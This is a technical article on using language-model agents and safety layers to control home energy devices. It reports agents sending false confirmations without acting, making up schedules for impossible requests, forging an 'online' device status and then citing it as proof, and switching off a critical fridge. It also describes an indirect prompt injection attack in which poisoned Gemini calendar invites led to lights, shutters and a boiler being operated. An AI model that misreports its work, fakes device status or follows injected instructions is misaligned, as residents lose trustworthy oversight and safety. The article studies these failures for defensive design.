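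The scenario with the 05:30 departure is more debatable than the others. The scoring treats the calendar as binding, so an agent that follows the resident's explicit request for overnight charging fails. A sensible person would ask the resident whether the calendar or the request is right, but none of the agent's six tools lets it do that.

### Correct words, wrong command

In the ordinary-day runs above, the models used function calling, in which a model returns a tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Jonah and colleagues repeated those runs with an interface that searches the model's free text for a command. Every model became less reliable. GPT-4o-mini's share of optimal schedules fell from 100% to 31%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only half of its runs.

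Claude wrote a fluent confirmation without calling any tool in 89% of its failed runs with a single appliance. The resident would read that the car was going to charge overnight and find it uncharged in the morning. Searching the log for failed commands would not reveal the problem, because no command was sent. An app can avoid this by generating the confirmation from the stored schedule instead of showing the model's text.

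The interface probably also explains why some models failed in an earlier test. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* tested three open models in October 2025 on a single day of Austrian prices, using a text interface. Each model scheduled a washing machine correctly in all five of its runs. When asked to schedule three appliances, Llama-3.3 succeeded five times, Qwen-3 once and GPT-OSS-120B never. With function calling, Qwen-3 scheduled all three appliances in each of Jonah and colleagues' 36 runs, though those runs also used different prompts and a single agent for all the appliances.

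Llama-3.3 had a perfect record in that earlier test, but the cheapest hours that day ended before the car had to leave, so it never had to choose between price and deadline. When Jonah and colleagues forced such choices, the same model was right half the time.

Impossible requests led to a different kind of false confirmation. If a six-hour charge doesn't fit before departure, the agent should report that. Qwen-3 instead made up a schedule in seven of 12 such runs and Llama-3.3 in six, while Claude and Gemini never did.

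The subtlest failure involved a 06:30 deadline that left no slack. With both prompts, Claude and Gemini gave the correct deadline in their explanations but scheduled charging to start one half-hour slot too late. Half an hour at 7.4 kW is 3.7 kWh, so the driver would lose roughly 20 km of range. The same error in a schedule for the house's total load could turn on two large devices at once. The models may have made the error when converting a clock time into one of 48 numbered slots, where it is easy to be off by one.

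Someone who reviewed the explanation would have approved the schedule. The validator that Jonah and colleagues recommend must therefore check the committed schedule, including for missing and duplicate entries, and ignore the explanation.

### Why a better prompt is an unreliable repair

The guided prompt raised Qwen-3's score by 15 percentage points and cut Llama-3.3's by 23. Jonah and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the individual results suggest that guidance helped where a model had the relevant facts but gave them the wrong priority. With guidance, Gemini's correct runs rose from one of three to all three on the conflicting instruction, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from three of six to all six on impossible requests.

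Adding a sentence about priorities did not reduce GPT-4o-mini's power-cap failures, because respecting the cap requires working out which appliances run at the same time and adding up their power.

Llama-3.3 often ended a run without committing anything, even when a valid schedule existed. It may have been unable to combine the added duties with the rest of the task. With the guided prompt, it no longer reported any impossible request correctly and usually failed to recover from the price tool's error. Some of these changes are based on three runs per prompt, so only the overall drop, from 24 to 15 correct runs out of 39, deserves much weight.

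*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* added guidance in stages and found that agents needed very specific instructions to identify the most expensive three hours of the day, even though they had a tool to calculate the necessary sums. Without guidance, no model used the tool, and all 15 answers were wrong. When a sentence in the prompt told the models to use it, Llama-3.3 called the tool every time but still gave the wrong answer every time. All 15 answers were right only after the prompt explained how to set the window's length and that the largest sum marks the most expensive period. Developers can't write such instructions for every question, because residents will ask some that they didn't foresee.

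### A power cut in a simulated home

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave agents much wider powers. They connected nine models to Home Assistant through an interface with more than 90 tools and simulated power cuts in a test home with simulated devices. The agents got four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. Before the cut, they were supposed to charge the car, whose battery then supplied the house. During the cut, they had to keep critical devices running, and afterwards return every device to its earlier state.

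Each model was tested on 15 versions of each warning period, with different faults and starting charges, under two prompts, for a total of 15 × 3 × 9 × 2 = 810 runs. With the original prompt, deepseek-v4.1-flash repaired 96% of the faults, qwen3.8-27b repaired 94%, and gpt-5-nano repaired only 20%.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez sorted the failures they found in the agents' logs into six classes. The simplest is inaction. For example, gpt-oss-120b was warned of a power cut four hours ahead and recommended charging the car, but then claimed to have no tool for it, although it had one. Another class, assumptions, covers agents that relied on defaults or their own earlier notes without checking the device. In one case, gpt-oss-20b did not change the charging settings, so the car reached 49% when it could have reached 69%.

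Incorrect context means applying a rule in the wrong situation. One prompt contained the sensible rule not to charge the car while it powers the house, and deepseek-v4.1-flash kept following it after the power came back, so the car stayed uncharged. In tool navigation failures, the agent picks the right action but can't carry it out. The model gemma-4-26b-a4b first couldn't find the tool it needed, then gave it a list instead of the single device name it required, and succeeded on the third attempt. In an example of role drift, gpt-5-nano responded to a disaster alert by starting to write a software bug report instead of preparing the house.

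The sixth class, safety concerns, includes the two worst cases. In one, during a power cut, gpt-oss-20b switched off the fridge to save energy, although the system had labelled it as critical.

In the other case, a television's smart plug did not reconnect after the cut. Many home devices report their status through MQTT, a protocol in which a central program passes on short messages and can store the latest one for programs that connect later. The agent, running on gpt-5-mini, published an "online" message on the plug's behalf. It later cited that status as proof that the plug had recovered, and Home Assistant showed the dead plug as working.

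The same false message matters little for a television plug, but it could hide a failed heat pump in January. The energy manager would not raise an alarm, and the residents would discover the fault only when the house got cold. Measured power gives an independent check on a heat pump or car charger, because a device that should be running but draws no power is probably not working. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez don't give the number of runs in which an agent falsified a status, but one confirmed case is enough to show that a reported status doesn't prove that the device is working if the agent can write that status.

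The second prompt in the study came from GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites a prompt based on trial runs, in this case in 38 other simulated homes. This prompt made the agents better at preserving the car's charge but worse at supplying critical devices. With qwen3.8-27b, the average charge left in the car rose from 20% to 28%, while the share of critical demand met fell from 84% to 62%, and from 75% to 47% when there was no warning. Six of the nine models clearly shifted in this direction.

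Some trade-off is unavoidable because both goals draw on the same battery, and a household that has to evacuate needs the car. But 28% is still below the study's 30% minimum for evacuation, and the study's list of critical devices includes machines that help people breathe at night. A prompt optimiser will make such trade-offs whenever they improve its score. Critical loads therefore have to be protected by a fixed limit outside the prompt, just as a minimum temperature should be a fixed limit rather than a penalty in an optimiser's cost function.

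Most of the models in these tests are weaker than the best available in late 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3 date from 2024, and many of the nine models in the power-cut study are small enough to run on a home computer. Stronger models would probably make fewer scheduling errors. But small models will remain attractive because they cost little, keep household data private and still work when the internet connection fails. According to Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, qwen3.8-27b needs only about 14 GB of memory.

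### Instructions hidden in data

Agents can also fail because someone attacks them. An agent that reads a calendar, messages or device names may read text that other people wrote. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them as if they came from the resident. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In 2025, three researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in a Tel Aviv apartment. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), they hid instructions in calendar invitations. When someone asked Gemini to summarize the week's events, it also processed the instructions, and it later switched off the lights, opened the shutters and turned on a boiler. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI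 system to have physical consequences.

The researchers had reported the flaws to Google that February, six months before presenting them publicly. Google's Andy Wen told Wired that no malicious hackers had used them and that such attacks were "exceedingly rare" in practice. He also objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. They replied that some of their 14 attacks also worked through the subject line of an email or the title of a document.

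Google introduced several fixes, including models that detect suspicious text and more requests for the user's confirmation before Gemini acts. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists five layers of defence, including a confirmation framework. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

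A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is which, but the marks are also text. In response to advice that agents should keep the two unambiguously apart, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, pointed out that this isn't possible.

*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* describes a reasonable defence that leaves a gap. The system limits requests to 150 characters, compares them with more than 50 patterns typical of attacks, and wraps them in tags that mark them as untrusted. These measures stopped the malicious requests its developers invented, but they check only what the user types. Calendar entries reach the model later, as the result of a tool call. The agent reads only the title and time of each event, but the researchers in the Gemini demonstration put their instructions in the titles.

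False information can cause harm even if it contains no instructions. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez propose that agents learn about upcoming power cuts from public news feeds. A forged warning could then make thousands of homes charge their cars at full power at the same time, and a filter for suspicious commands would not catch it. An agent should act on such a warning only if the energy manager can authenticate its source, and the random start delay must still apply to any charging the warning triggers.

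The safest approach is to keep free text away from the agent that schedules devices. A separate program, or a second model without any tools, can read the calendar and return a single departure time. Ordinary code then checks that the result is a time within the next day or so. A malicious calendar entry could still produce a wrong departure time and leave the car uncharged, but it couldn't turn on a boiler.

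### Which tools and permissions an agent should have

Each of these failures was possible only because the agent had a particular tool. For example, it could report the dead plug as online only because it could publish messages in the plug's name. An agent for home energy needs far fewer than 90 tools, and its designers can use the test failures to decide which permissions to give it.

| Resource | Access for the agent | What this prevents |
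|---|---|---|
| Prices, forecasts, meter readings | Read | Schedules based on guesses |
| Calendar, messages, device names | Only checked values, such as a departure time | Hidden instructions |
| Schedules | Propose, with a validator to accept or reject | Exceeded grid limit, missed departure |
| Questions to the resident, reports of impossible requests | Always available | Invented schedules |
| Device status and logs | Read | False status reports |
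| Battery reserve, minimum temperatures, current limits, tariff settings | Read; the resident or installer changes them | Limits traded away for a lower cost |
| Power supply to the fridge, heat pump and medical equipment | None | Critical devices switched off |
| Tools that can send any message, call any service or write any register | None | Ways around all the other restrictions |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. A developer may withhold the tool for changing the battery reserve but leave in a general tool that can write to every setting in the house, including the inverter's permanent settings, where repeated writes wear out its memory.

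These permissions have to be set in the agent's account with the energy manager, so that a forbidden command fails whatever the model outputs. A model can ignore a prompt instruction not to touch the reserve, and models often ignored such instructions in the tests under conflict. Gavish describes a similar layer at Google, with fixed policies on user confirmation and on which tools an agent may use together. In a home, such a policy could require the resident to approve every device command in any session where the agent has read outside text.

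Adding a seemingly harmless tool can also make results worse. When Jonah and colleagues gave their agents weather and solar forecasts, the daily bill fell by £0.14 on overcast days but rose by £0.15 on sunny ones. On sunny days, the agents had shifted consumption towards the household's own solar power even though the grid price at noon was often negative. Developers should therefore test how each tool affects the bill before adding it.

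The best agents in the power-cut study repaired almost all faults, partly because they had access to everything. An agent limited to the access in the table would have to leave some of those repairs to a person. Narrow repair tools are a reasonable compromise, such as one that restarts a particular plug and then reads its measured power.

Asking the resident for confirmation helps only if the request doesn't depend on the model. Jung includes confirmation among the control agent's safeguards, but measured an average confirmation rate of 86.8% over 30 simulated control runs. The energy manager should therefore send the request itself, worded from the actual command, such as "Charge the car at 7.4 kW from 01:00 to 07:00?", and accept only a deliberate tap in the app as approval, not a chat reply. A resident who gets ten requests a day will soon approve them all unread, so the energy manager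 should let routine schedules through after validation and ask only about unusual ones.

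## Bounding commands before they reach the equipment

Permissions determine which devices a controller can command, but a permitted command can still set a harmful value. The safety layer checks that value using only the command, the latest measurements and a list of limits. The same code can therefore protect a house from harmful commands whether they come from rules, an optimiser, a learned policy or a language model.

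### Writing the limits

The values in this table are examples, and each home needs its own.

| Limit | Written as | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device power | minimum ≤ power ≤ maximum | Wallbox: 0, or 1.4 to 7.4 kW | The command alone |
| Grid limit | house + car + battery charging − solar ≤ limit | 9.2 kW | Current measurements |
| State of charge | minimum ≤ charge at the end of the step ≤ maximum | 20 to 95% | Reported charge, power and duration |
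| Room temperature | temperature ≥ minimum at every moment | 18 °C | A thermometer and a model of the house |
| Ramp | change in power ≤ rate × time | 1 kW per minute | The previous setpoint |
| Minimum run and rest | no stop soon after a start, no start soon after a stop | Compressor: run 20 minutes, rest 10 | Times of the last start and stop |
| Switching budget | starts per day ≤ N | 13 for a wallbox contactor | A counter that survives restarts |
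| Cycling budget | energy discharged per day ≤ E | 14.8 kWh | Battery meter |
| Cost budget | extra cost compared with a plain rule ≤ B | €2 a day | Prices and the month's peak so far |

The first check needs no sensors, so little can go wrong with it. The temperature check depends on a model's prediction of how the indoor temperature will change over the next few hours, so it is only as reliable as that model.

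Checks on stored energy must account for how long a command will last. Suppose a 13.5 kWh battery is at 22% and the reserve is 20%, which leaves 0.27 kWh available. Discharging at 5 kW is within the battery's power limit but would use that energy in just over three minutes. If the controller sends a new setpoint every 15 minutes, the battery can discharge at no more than about 1.1 kW without going below the reserve.

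The budgets follow from equipment lifetimes. Spreading a contactor's 50,000 operations over ten years allows 13 a day, and spreading a battery's 6,000 cycles over 15 years allows 1.1 a day, or 14.8 kWh for this battery. A switching budget should count starts but never block a stop, because the wallbox must still be able to switch off when the house exceeds its grid limit. For the same reason, a ramp limit should slow increases in consumption but not emergency reductions.

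Most of a household's costs build up slowly, so the energy manager can keep a running total and switch to the plain rule once the cost budget is used up. But a single quarter-hour can cost €17.50 in peak charges, so before sending a command, the safety layer has to estimate the average power over the current quarter-hour and compare it with the month's peak.

In a home with a three-phase connection, the grid limit applies to the current in each phase. House 2 in Brussels had a 17.2 kVA connection, or about 25 A per phase. A wallbox that draws 7.4 kW from one phase takes 32 A, which overloads that phase even though the house is using less than half of the connection's total capacity.

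Deadlines can also become limits. Ruddick (2025), in *D5.2 Multi-energy community energy management*, describes how the Brussels software made sure that cars were charged on time:

buffer = (target charge − current charge) × (longest buffer − shortest buffer) + shortest buffer

The buffer for a car ranged from three minutes to four hours. A car at 40% with a target of 80% got a buffer of 98 minutes. Every five seconds, the software checked whether the car could still reach its target with the buffer left before departure. If it couldn't, the car charged at full power for the next minute. At 7.4 kW, this car needs about three hours and 25 minutes to reach its target, so for a 7 a.m. departure, forced charging would begin just before 2 a.m.

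### Limits that must hold, and preferences

A limit must hold if crossing it could injure someone, damage equipment or cut off the power. These limits include cable currents, the grid limit, minimum temperatures and the battery reserve. Low cost, a room warmer than the minimum and use of the household's own solar power are preferences, which an optimiser can trade against each other. Charging the car by its departure time is usually a preference with a high weight, but the driver should be able to make it binding.

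Sometimes no command can satisfy every limit. Suppose it is −10 °C outside, the battery is empty, and cooking and other appliances draw 7 kW. Running the heat pump at 3 kW would bring the total to 10 kW, which is over the grid limit, and the energy manager can't turn off the oven. Pausing the heat pump for 20 minutes would cool a leaky house from 19 °C to about 18.5 °C, while a blown fuse would stop the heating altogether. The grid limit should therefore come first here, followed by the indoor temperature, the battery reserve and car charging. A household that depends on medical equipment may need to rank the reserve higher.

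Without such an order of priority, an optimiser may report that there is no solution. The usual remedy is to let it break the less important limits at a very high penalty, so that it always returns the least harmful command. The limit on charging current should never be relaxed in this way, since the wallbox can always reduce the current to zero.

In Brussels, the rule that forced charging before a deadline often conflicted with the grid limit. The trial required every home battery to be full at 15:00, and if a car also needed charging then, the two together could easily exceed the limit. Ruddick and colleagues found that this conflict was one of the main reasons the safety layer intervened under the fixed rules. Most homes have no such deadline for the battery, but a cheap tariff that ends at a fixed time could have a similar effect.

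### Rejecting, masking and replacing commands

Suppose a house draws 3 kW and its panels produce 0.5 kW. The controller requests 7.4 kW for the car and 3 kW to charge the battery. The house would import 3 − 0.5 + 7.4 + 3 = 12.9 kW, which is 3.7 kW above a grid limit of 9.2 kW.

A validator rejects the whole request if any part of it breaks a limit. It is simple to write and test, and it never sends a command that nobody proposed. It suits language-model agents, which can receive the reason for the rejection and try again a limited number of times. However, the car still needs charging after a rejection, so another controller has to take over if the agent runs out of attempts. A validator that checks tomorrow's schedule also relies on forecasts, so it may accept a plan that later breaks the grid limit because someone turns on the oven. The house therefore still needs a check on live measurements.

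Masking removes forbidden commands before the controller chooses. A typical wallbox accepts zero or any whole number of amperes from 6 to 32, which gives 28 options. In the example, an idle battery leaves 6.7 kW for the car, so the mask removes every option above 29 A. If the battery charges at 3 kW, the mask has to remove every option above 16 A. The mask must therefore cover combinations of battery and car charger commands, or the controller must choose the command for one device before the other. Continuous power settings must first be divided into steps.

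*Towards Safe Model-Free Building Energy Management using Masked Reinforcement Learning* reports costs 6% lower than a rule-based controller's, with the safety rules enforced throughout learning. An agent with a mask also spends no time trying commands known to be forbidden.

A fallback policy replaces a forbidden command with one from a simple, tested controller. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Camargo and colleagues, 2023) introduced two methods, SafeFallback and GiveSafe. Both keep the constraints separate from the learning algorithm and don't need to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

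In the simulation, an ordinary learning agent began at 35.5% of the benchmark performance. OptLayer, an earlier method based on projection, began at 77.8%, GiveSafe at 82.8% and SafeFallback at 94.6%. SafeFallback's early lead probably came from its fallback policy, which already ran the system reasonably well. It eventually reached 102.9%.

The constraints also held when Ceusters and colleagues replaced the learning agent with random commands. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the agent has learned, provided the constraint functions are known and correct and the fallback itself is permitted in the current situation. A simple fallback rule such as "charge the car at full power" would break the grid limit in the example.

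### Projecting to the nearest permitted command

Projection changes the request as little as possible. In the example, the car and the battery can use 9.2 − 3 + 0.5 = 6.7 kW between them, so the calculation is

minimise (car − 7.4)² + (battery − 3)², subject to car + battery ≤ 6.7

Squaring makes one large cut count for more than two small ones that add up to the same amount. The sum of the squared cuts is therefore smallest when both devices are cut equally, by 3.7 ÷ 2 = 1.85 kW each. The car then gets 5.55 kW and the battery 1.15 kW.

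| Grid limit | Excess | Equal cut: car and battery | Battery cut first: car and battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 kW | 3.7 kW | 5.55 and 1.15 kW | 6.7 and 0 kW |
| 8.7 kW | 4.2 kW | 5.3 and 0.9 kW | 6.2 and 0 kW |

The nearest command is not always the most useful. If the car leaves at seven and the battery can wait until noon to charge, it is better to cut the battery's power first. The designer can set this priority directly or multiply each squared change by a weight. If the car's weight is four times the battery's, the car takes one fifth of the cut and the battery four fifths.

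With a limit of 8.7 kW, that would cut the car's power by 0.84 kW and the battery's by 3.36 kW, so the battery would discharge at 0.36 kW instead of charging. This is acceptable if the battery is above its reserve and delivers the power. Otherwise, its lower bound has to be zero, and the car gets 6.2 kW.

The energy manager must still convert the result to a setting the wallbox accepts. At 230 V, 5.3 kW is slightly more than 23 A, so it sends 23 A. It must always round down, and it must send zero when less than the wallbox's 1.4 kW minimum is left.

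The formula in Ruddick and colleagues' preprint needs correcting before developers use it. The printed objective adds the changes to the two devices and then squares the sum. Any division of the 3.7 kW would then give the same result, and raising one device by 3 kW while cutting the other by 3 kW would count as no change. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a search for the closest permitted command. Ruddick's 2025 account of the trial leaves out the formula.

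The Brussels layer, OptLayerPolicy, combined projection with a fallback. It was supposed to discard any request that was too far from anything permitted, on the reasoning that such a request was unlikely to be a good one. The battery would then store surplus solar power and supply the house, while the layer calculated how much power was left for the car.

The preprint gives the threshold for this switch as 1,000,000 without a unit. If the unit is watts, no house could have reached it. If the layer compared the threshold with half the square of its correction in watts, a correction of 1.4 kW would have been enough.

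Enforcing a temperature limit is harder because the safety layer controls power, and the temperature responds hours later. In *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a thermal model to calculate the range of cooling levels that would keep a room within its limits once the temperature had settled. The layer moved any request outside that range to the nearest value inside it, and the agent received a penalty proportional to the correction.

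A house may take more than a day to settle, and this calculation doesn't limit the temperature in the meantime. Huo and colleagues also considered only summer days with the air conditioning always on. Their simulated building used the same thermal parameters as the safety layer, so the test couldn't show what happens when the safety layer's model is wrong.

### Slowing down before a limit

A barrier function measures how far the house is from a limit and restricts how quickly that distance may shrink. For a minimum temperature of 18 °C, the distance is h = T − 18, and the layer permits a command only if

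h at the next step ≥ (1 − α) × h now

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and steps of 15 minutes, the room can lose at most a fifth of its remaining distance in each step. That is 0.4 °C when the room is at 20 °C, 0.1 °C at 18.5 °C and nothing at 18 °C.

A leaky house with a time constant of 20 hours cools by 0.25 °C in 15 minutes without heating when it is 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, so the heat pump can pause. At 19.2 °C indoors, the 15-minute drop equals the maximum the rule allows, and below that temperature the heat pump has to run. At −10 °C outdoors, this threshold rises to 19.9 °C, so the margin grows in cold weather without anyone changing a setting. A check that looked only at the next step would let the room cool almost to 18 °C. If the compressor then had to stay off for another ten minutes, it could not prevent a violation.

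The barrier keeps the room above 18 °C only if the thermal model is right and the heat pump is powerful enough. Some researchers train a neural network to learn the barrier from data. This avoids building a thermal model, but the network's errors rule out a strict guarantee. In simulated buildings, learning controllers broke comfort limits less often with a learned barrier than without one, but in summer fixed rules kept the rooms within their limits far more reliably.

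| Method | What it guarantees | On what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | No schedule that breaks a listed limit reaches a device | The forecasts are right, and something else runs the house after a rejection |
| Masking | The controller can't choose a forbidden command | The mask covers combinations and leaves at least one option |
| Projection | Commands meet the limits and stay close to the request | Measurements and device models are accurate, and the solver finds a solution |
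| Barrier function | The house stays within the limit over time | The model is right, and the equipment is powerful enough |
| Fallback policy | Familiar behaviour whenever a request fails the check | The check detects the violation, and the fallback meets the limits |

These methods work well together. A validator can check the next day's schedule, a barrier can keep the room temperature within its limits, and a projection every few seconds can keep the house below its grid limit.

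### How the Brussels layer fell short

The safety layer in Brussels checked the controllers' setpoints every five seconds, nearly 830,000 times for each controller over the trial. All four controllers still exceeded the limit at times.

| Controller | Energy above 9.2 kW | What made the layer intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 27.1 Wh | About half an hour of unusually high household use |
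| Model predictive control | 295.5 Wh | Batteries that delivered less than the model assumed |
| Fixed rules | 408.4 Wh | Batteries that ran empty early, then had to charge at the same time as the car |
| Reinforcement learning | 593.9 Wh | Exploration at high power, and later the same pattern as the rules |

The tree did best partly because its power commands were rarely high. In house 1, for example, it usually charged the car at 1.3 or 3.9 kW, which left enough power for a kettle or an oven.

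These totals don't show how dangerous the overloads were. For example, 593.9 Wh could be 0.5 kW above the limit for 71 minutes or 5 kW above it for seven minutes, and a breaker responds very differently to the two. The totals also count only active power above 9.2 kW. The breakers in the single-phase houses reached their rating at about 8.7 kW, so an hour at 9.1 kW would overload a breaker without adding to the total.

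For the first half of the trial, the layer did not account for reactive power, and this error tripped the main breaker in house 3. Ruddick and colleagues fixed it by adding reactive power to the constraint, which made the optimisation problem harder to solve. A limit in amperes is simpler if a meter reports the current in each phase.

Most of the remaining excess came from undocumented battery behaviour at low charge. For example, if the house draws 4 kW, the car charges at 7.4 kW and the battery supplies 3 kW, the house imports 8.4 kW, which is within the limit. If the battery then stops discharging at 5% charge, imports jump to 11.4 kW. The safety layer's model assumed the battery would keep discharging, so the layer sometimes corrected too little and sometimes didn't intervene at all. The optimiser made the same assumption, and a safety layer can't catch a controller's mistake when both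 rely on the same wrong assumption.

Measurements taken at different times caused large but brief errors. For example, a house draws 3 kW, all from its solar panels. A cloud then cuts solar output to 1 kW, but the layer still has the old grid reading of zero. It calculates that the house is using only 1 kW and allows the car 2 kW too much.

The household load was also 150 to 200 W off because the electric heaters that simulated it behaved differently when hot than when cold. Other modelling errors were usually only 10 to 20 W, but the battery in house 3 took 35 to 40 seconds to reach a new setpoint.

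The layer's solver also crashed occasionally. Ruddick and colleagues considered the number of crashes low but found no clear cause. If the solver fails, the energy manager should never send the unchecked command. With only two devices and one grid limit, a few lines of arithmetic can replace the solver.

### Turning errors into margins

Measured errors can determine how far below the limit the energy manager should aim. For Brussels, the lasting errors were up to 200 W for the household load and 20 W for modelling:

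8.7 kW − 0.20 kW − 0.02 kW = 8.48 kW

Rounding down gives a working limit of 8.4 kW. The car receives at most 0.3 kWh less per hour than it would with a limit of 8.7 kW. Adding the errors assumes that they all point the same way. Engineers sometimes combine independent random errors into a smaller total, but a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction all day. In a real home, the meter measures consumption directly, so the meter's error must replace the 200 W.

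A fixed margin can't cover a battery that suddenly stops supplying 3 kW. The energy manager can avoid this by assuming no discharge below about 15% charge, or whatever level tests of that battery suggest. It should also correct the car's power from the measured total:

new car power = current car power + limit − measured import

If the house imports 11.4 kW while the car charges at 7.4 kW, everything else draws a net 4 kW, so a limit of 8.4 kW leaves 4.4 kW for the car. The formula needs no battery model, because the meter measures the combined effect of everything in the house. This method corrects an overload only after the overload begins, but a main fuse can carry a moderate overload for much longer than a few seconds.

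Such corrections mustn't repeat too quickly. If the energy manager adjusts a battery that takes 40 seconds to respond, eight checks will pass before the first correction takes full effect. Software that cuts another kilowatt at each check would cut far too much and then raise the power again, causing it to oscillate. The software should either wait for the device to respond or subtract corrections still in progress from the next one.

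A temperature margin also has to cover delays. The leaky house loses about 0.5 °C in half an hour when it is 0 °C outdoors. If the heat pump may have to wait that long before it restarts, and the thermometer can read 0.5 °C too high, the controller has to treat 19 °C as the minimum to keep the house above 18 °C.

Battery reserves need a margin too. One Brussels battery's reported charge regularly jumped by ten percentage points when the battery recalibrated. With a similar battery, a household that needs a true 20% reserve should set the reserve to 30%.

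Once the system is running, the energy manager can log the difference between predicted and measured grid power at every check, and these differences can be used to set better margins. With one check every five seconds, a margin that covers 99.9% of the differences still leaves about 17 larger errors a day, so the largest errors and their durations need separate review.

### When the check depends on a forecast

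A check that depends on future consumption or sunshine can fail even when its code is correct. *A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling Under Partial Observability* (Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods in a simulation of an Italian transport hub with a 10 MWh battery. The battery was allowed to charge only from surplus solar power and discharge only as much as the site needed. The controllers chose a power level for each hour using forecasts of solar output and demand rather than the actual values.

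| Method | Hours with a violation, as a share of active hours | Net energy cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive control with forecasts | 25.2% | €17.05 million |
| Learning with projection | 31.4% | €17.10 million |
| Learning with forbidden commands replaced by zero | 10.3% | €17.15 million |
| Learning with a penalty for violations | 16.5% | €17.22 million |
| Learning with a bonus for permitted commands | 10.5% | €17.22 million |
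| Learning with replacement and the bonus | 6.5% | €17.13 million |

Projecting commands led to violations three times as often as replacing them with zero, probably because a projected command lies exactly on the forecast limit, so even a small shortfall in solar power causes a violation. An idle battery can't exceed the solar surplus, however wrong the forecast is. Keeping projected commands a margin below the forecast limit would give some of the same protection.

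Over three quarters of violations occurred between 10:00 and 15:00, when solar output was highest and hardest to predict. Predictive control had no violations when Ghione and colleagues gave it perfect forecasts. In a home, a fast control loop can adjust the battery to the measured surplus every few seconds, so the system needs a forecast only for planning.

The best learning method had 74% fewer violations in active hours than predictive control and cost about €83,000 (0.5%) more. The comparison did not include control by fixed rules. The test covered all of 2023, including the 12 days used to train the agents, though these were only about 3% of the year.

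Safe learning doesn't yet have a clear advantage over simple rules in homes. The learning agents in Brussels were still training, and even with the safety layer they exceeded the grid limit by more energy than the rules did.

### When the layer hides a bad controller

A strict safety layer can make a poor controller look acceptable. If the optimiser requests too much power every evening and the layer always cuts it, the fuse doesn't blow and nobody investigates. The car may charge late every night, and the house will be unprotected if someone later weakens the layer. It is better to keep the layer and to record and count its interventions, which reveals the controller's errors without letting them blow fuses.

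The log should contain the requested command, the command sent, the limit that caused the change and the difference in kW. An operator can then calculate how often the layer intervenes and how much energy it shifts. A controller that makes 96 decisions a day and needs five corrections has an intervention rate of about 5%. If the rate in the same house doubles after an update or a change of season, the operator should find out why. If the layer changes most commands, it is effectively controlling the equipment, and a simple rule would probably do that better.

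A controller can have a low violation rate because it rarely uses the battery. In the Italian simulation, the controller with replacement by zero alone had violations in 1.3% of all hours, and the one that also had the bonus had them in 1.6%. Together with the rates for active hours, these figures imply that the first controller used the battery in about 12% of hours and the second in about 24%. The second had the lower violation rate when only active hours were counted.

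The number of interventions doesn't measure a controller's overall quality either. The fixed rules in Brussels needed more interventions than any other controller, yet they tied for the lowest bill. They needed so many because they emptied the battery early and always charged the car at full power. A lower charging setting might have avoided many of these interventions.

A learning agent also needs this information. The Brussels agents lost €1 of reward whenever the layer corrected them. That penalty was large, since charging a car at full power for 15 minutes costs about 39 cents at a wholesale price of 8 cents per kWh. But it was the same for a correction of 10 W as for one of 3 kW. Huo and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the correction, so the agent can learn how far off it was. As with lost commands, the agent's records must show what the device received.

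Intervention counts leave out overloads that the safety layer misses, such as those the batteries in Brussels caused. The operator should therefore also count every meter reading above the grid limit and treat any reading without a matching intervention as a fault in the layer.

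## Choosing what happens when commands stop

A safety layer can only check commands that arrive. If the router restarts or the optimiser's server crashes, the devices receive no commands, and each does whatever its maker or installer set it to do. Some keep following the last setpoint, some stop, and some return to their built-in control. The fail-safe state is the state a device enters by itself when it stops receiving valid commands. Someone has to choose this state for every device before the first outage.

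### Why "off" is not always safe

Unlike a circular saw, a heat pump or home battery is not necessarily safe when it stops. A heat pump that stops in January leaves the house cold, and a battery that has switched itself off is no use in a power cut. Carrying on with the last command is no better, because charging the battery at 5 kW may be right at two in the morning but expensive by six.

A fail-safe state has to be harmless for as long as the fault may last, which could be two weeks if the residents are on holiday. It should also depend on as little as possible, working without prices, a forecast or an internet connection, and preferably without any other device.

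For a battery, the usual choice is self-consumption with a reserve. The battery stores surplus solar power and supplies the house until its charge falls to the reserve. The inverter needs grid meter readings to do this, so the battery should stay idle if the meter fails too. The inverter must also store the resident's own reserve setting and return to it when commands stop. Otherwise, if the controller lowered the reserve to 5% for an evening of high prices and then crashed, the house would have almost nothing left for a power cut.

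A heat pump should return to its heating curve, the firmware's built-in rule that makes the water hotter as the weather gets colder. A simple curve might be

water temperature = 40 °C − 0.5 × outdoor temperature

which gives 35 °C when it is 10 °C outside and 45 °C at −10 °C. The heat pump can follow this for months with only its own outdoor sensor. The danger is a controller that overwrites the curve with a fixed setpoint of, say, 30 °C for an expensive hour and then disappears. An offset that lapses is safer, because the curve stays in place underneath.

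What a wallbox should do when commands stop depends on how much power the rest of the house can draw. Charging at 6 A on one phase from 6 pm to 7 am adds about 28 percentage points to a 60 kWh car battery, which is enough for most commutes. If nobody knows what else may be running, the wallbox has to stop charging.

| Device | What has failed | Fail-safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Commands only | Self-consumption down to the resident's reserve |
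| Battery | Commands and grid meter | Idle |
| Battery | The public grid | Supply the house, including from the reserve, if the wiring allows it |
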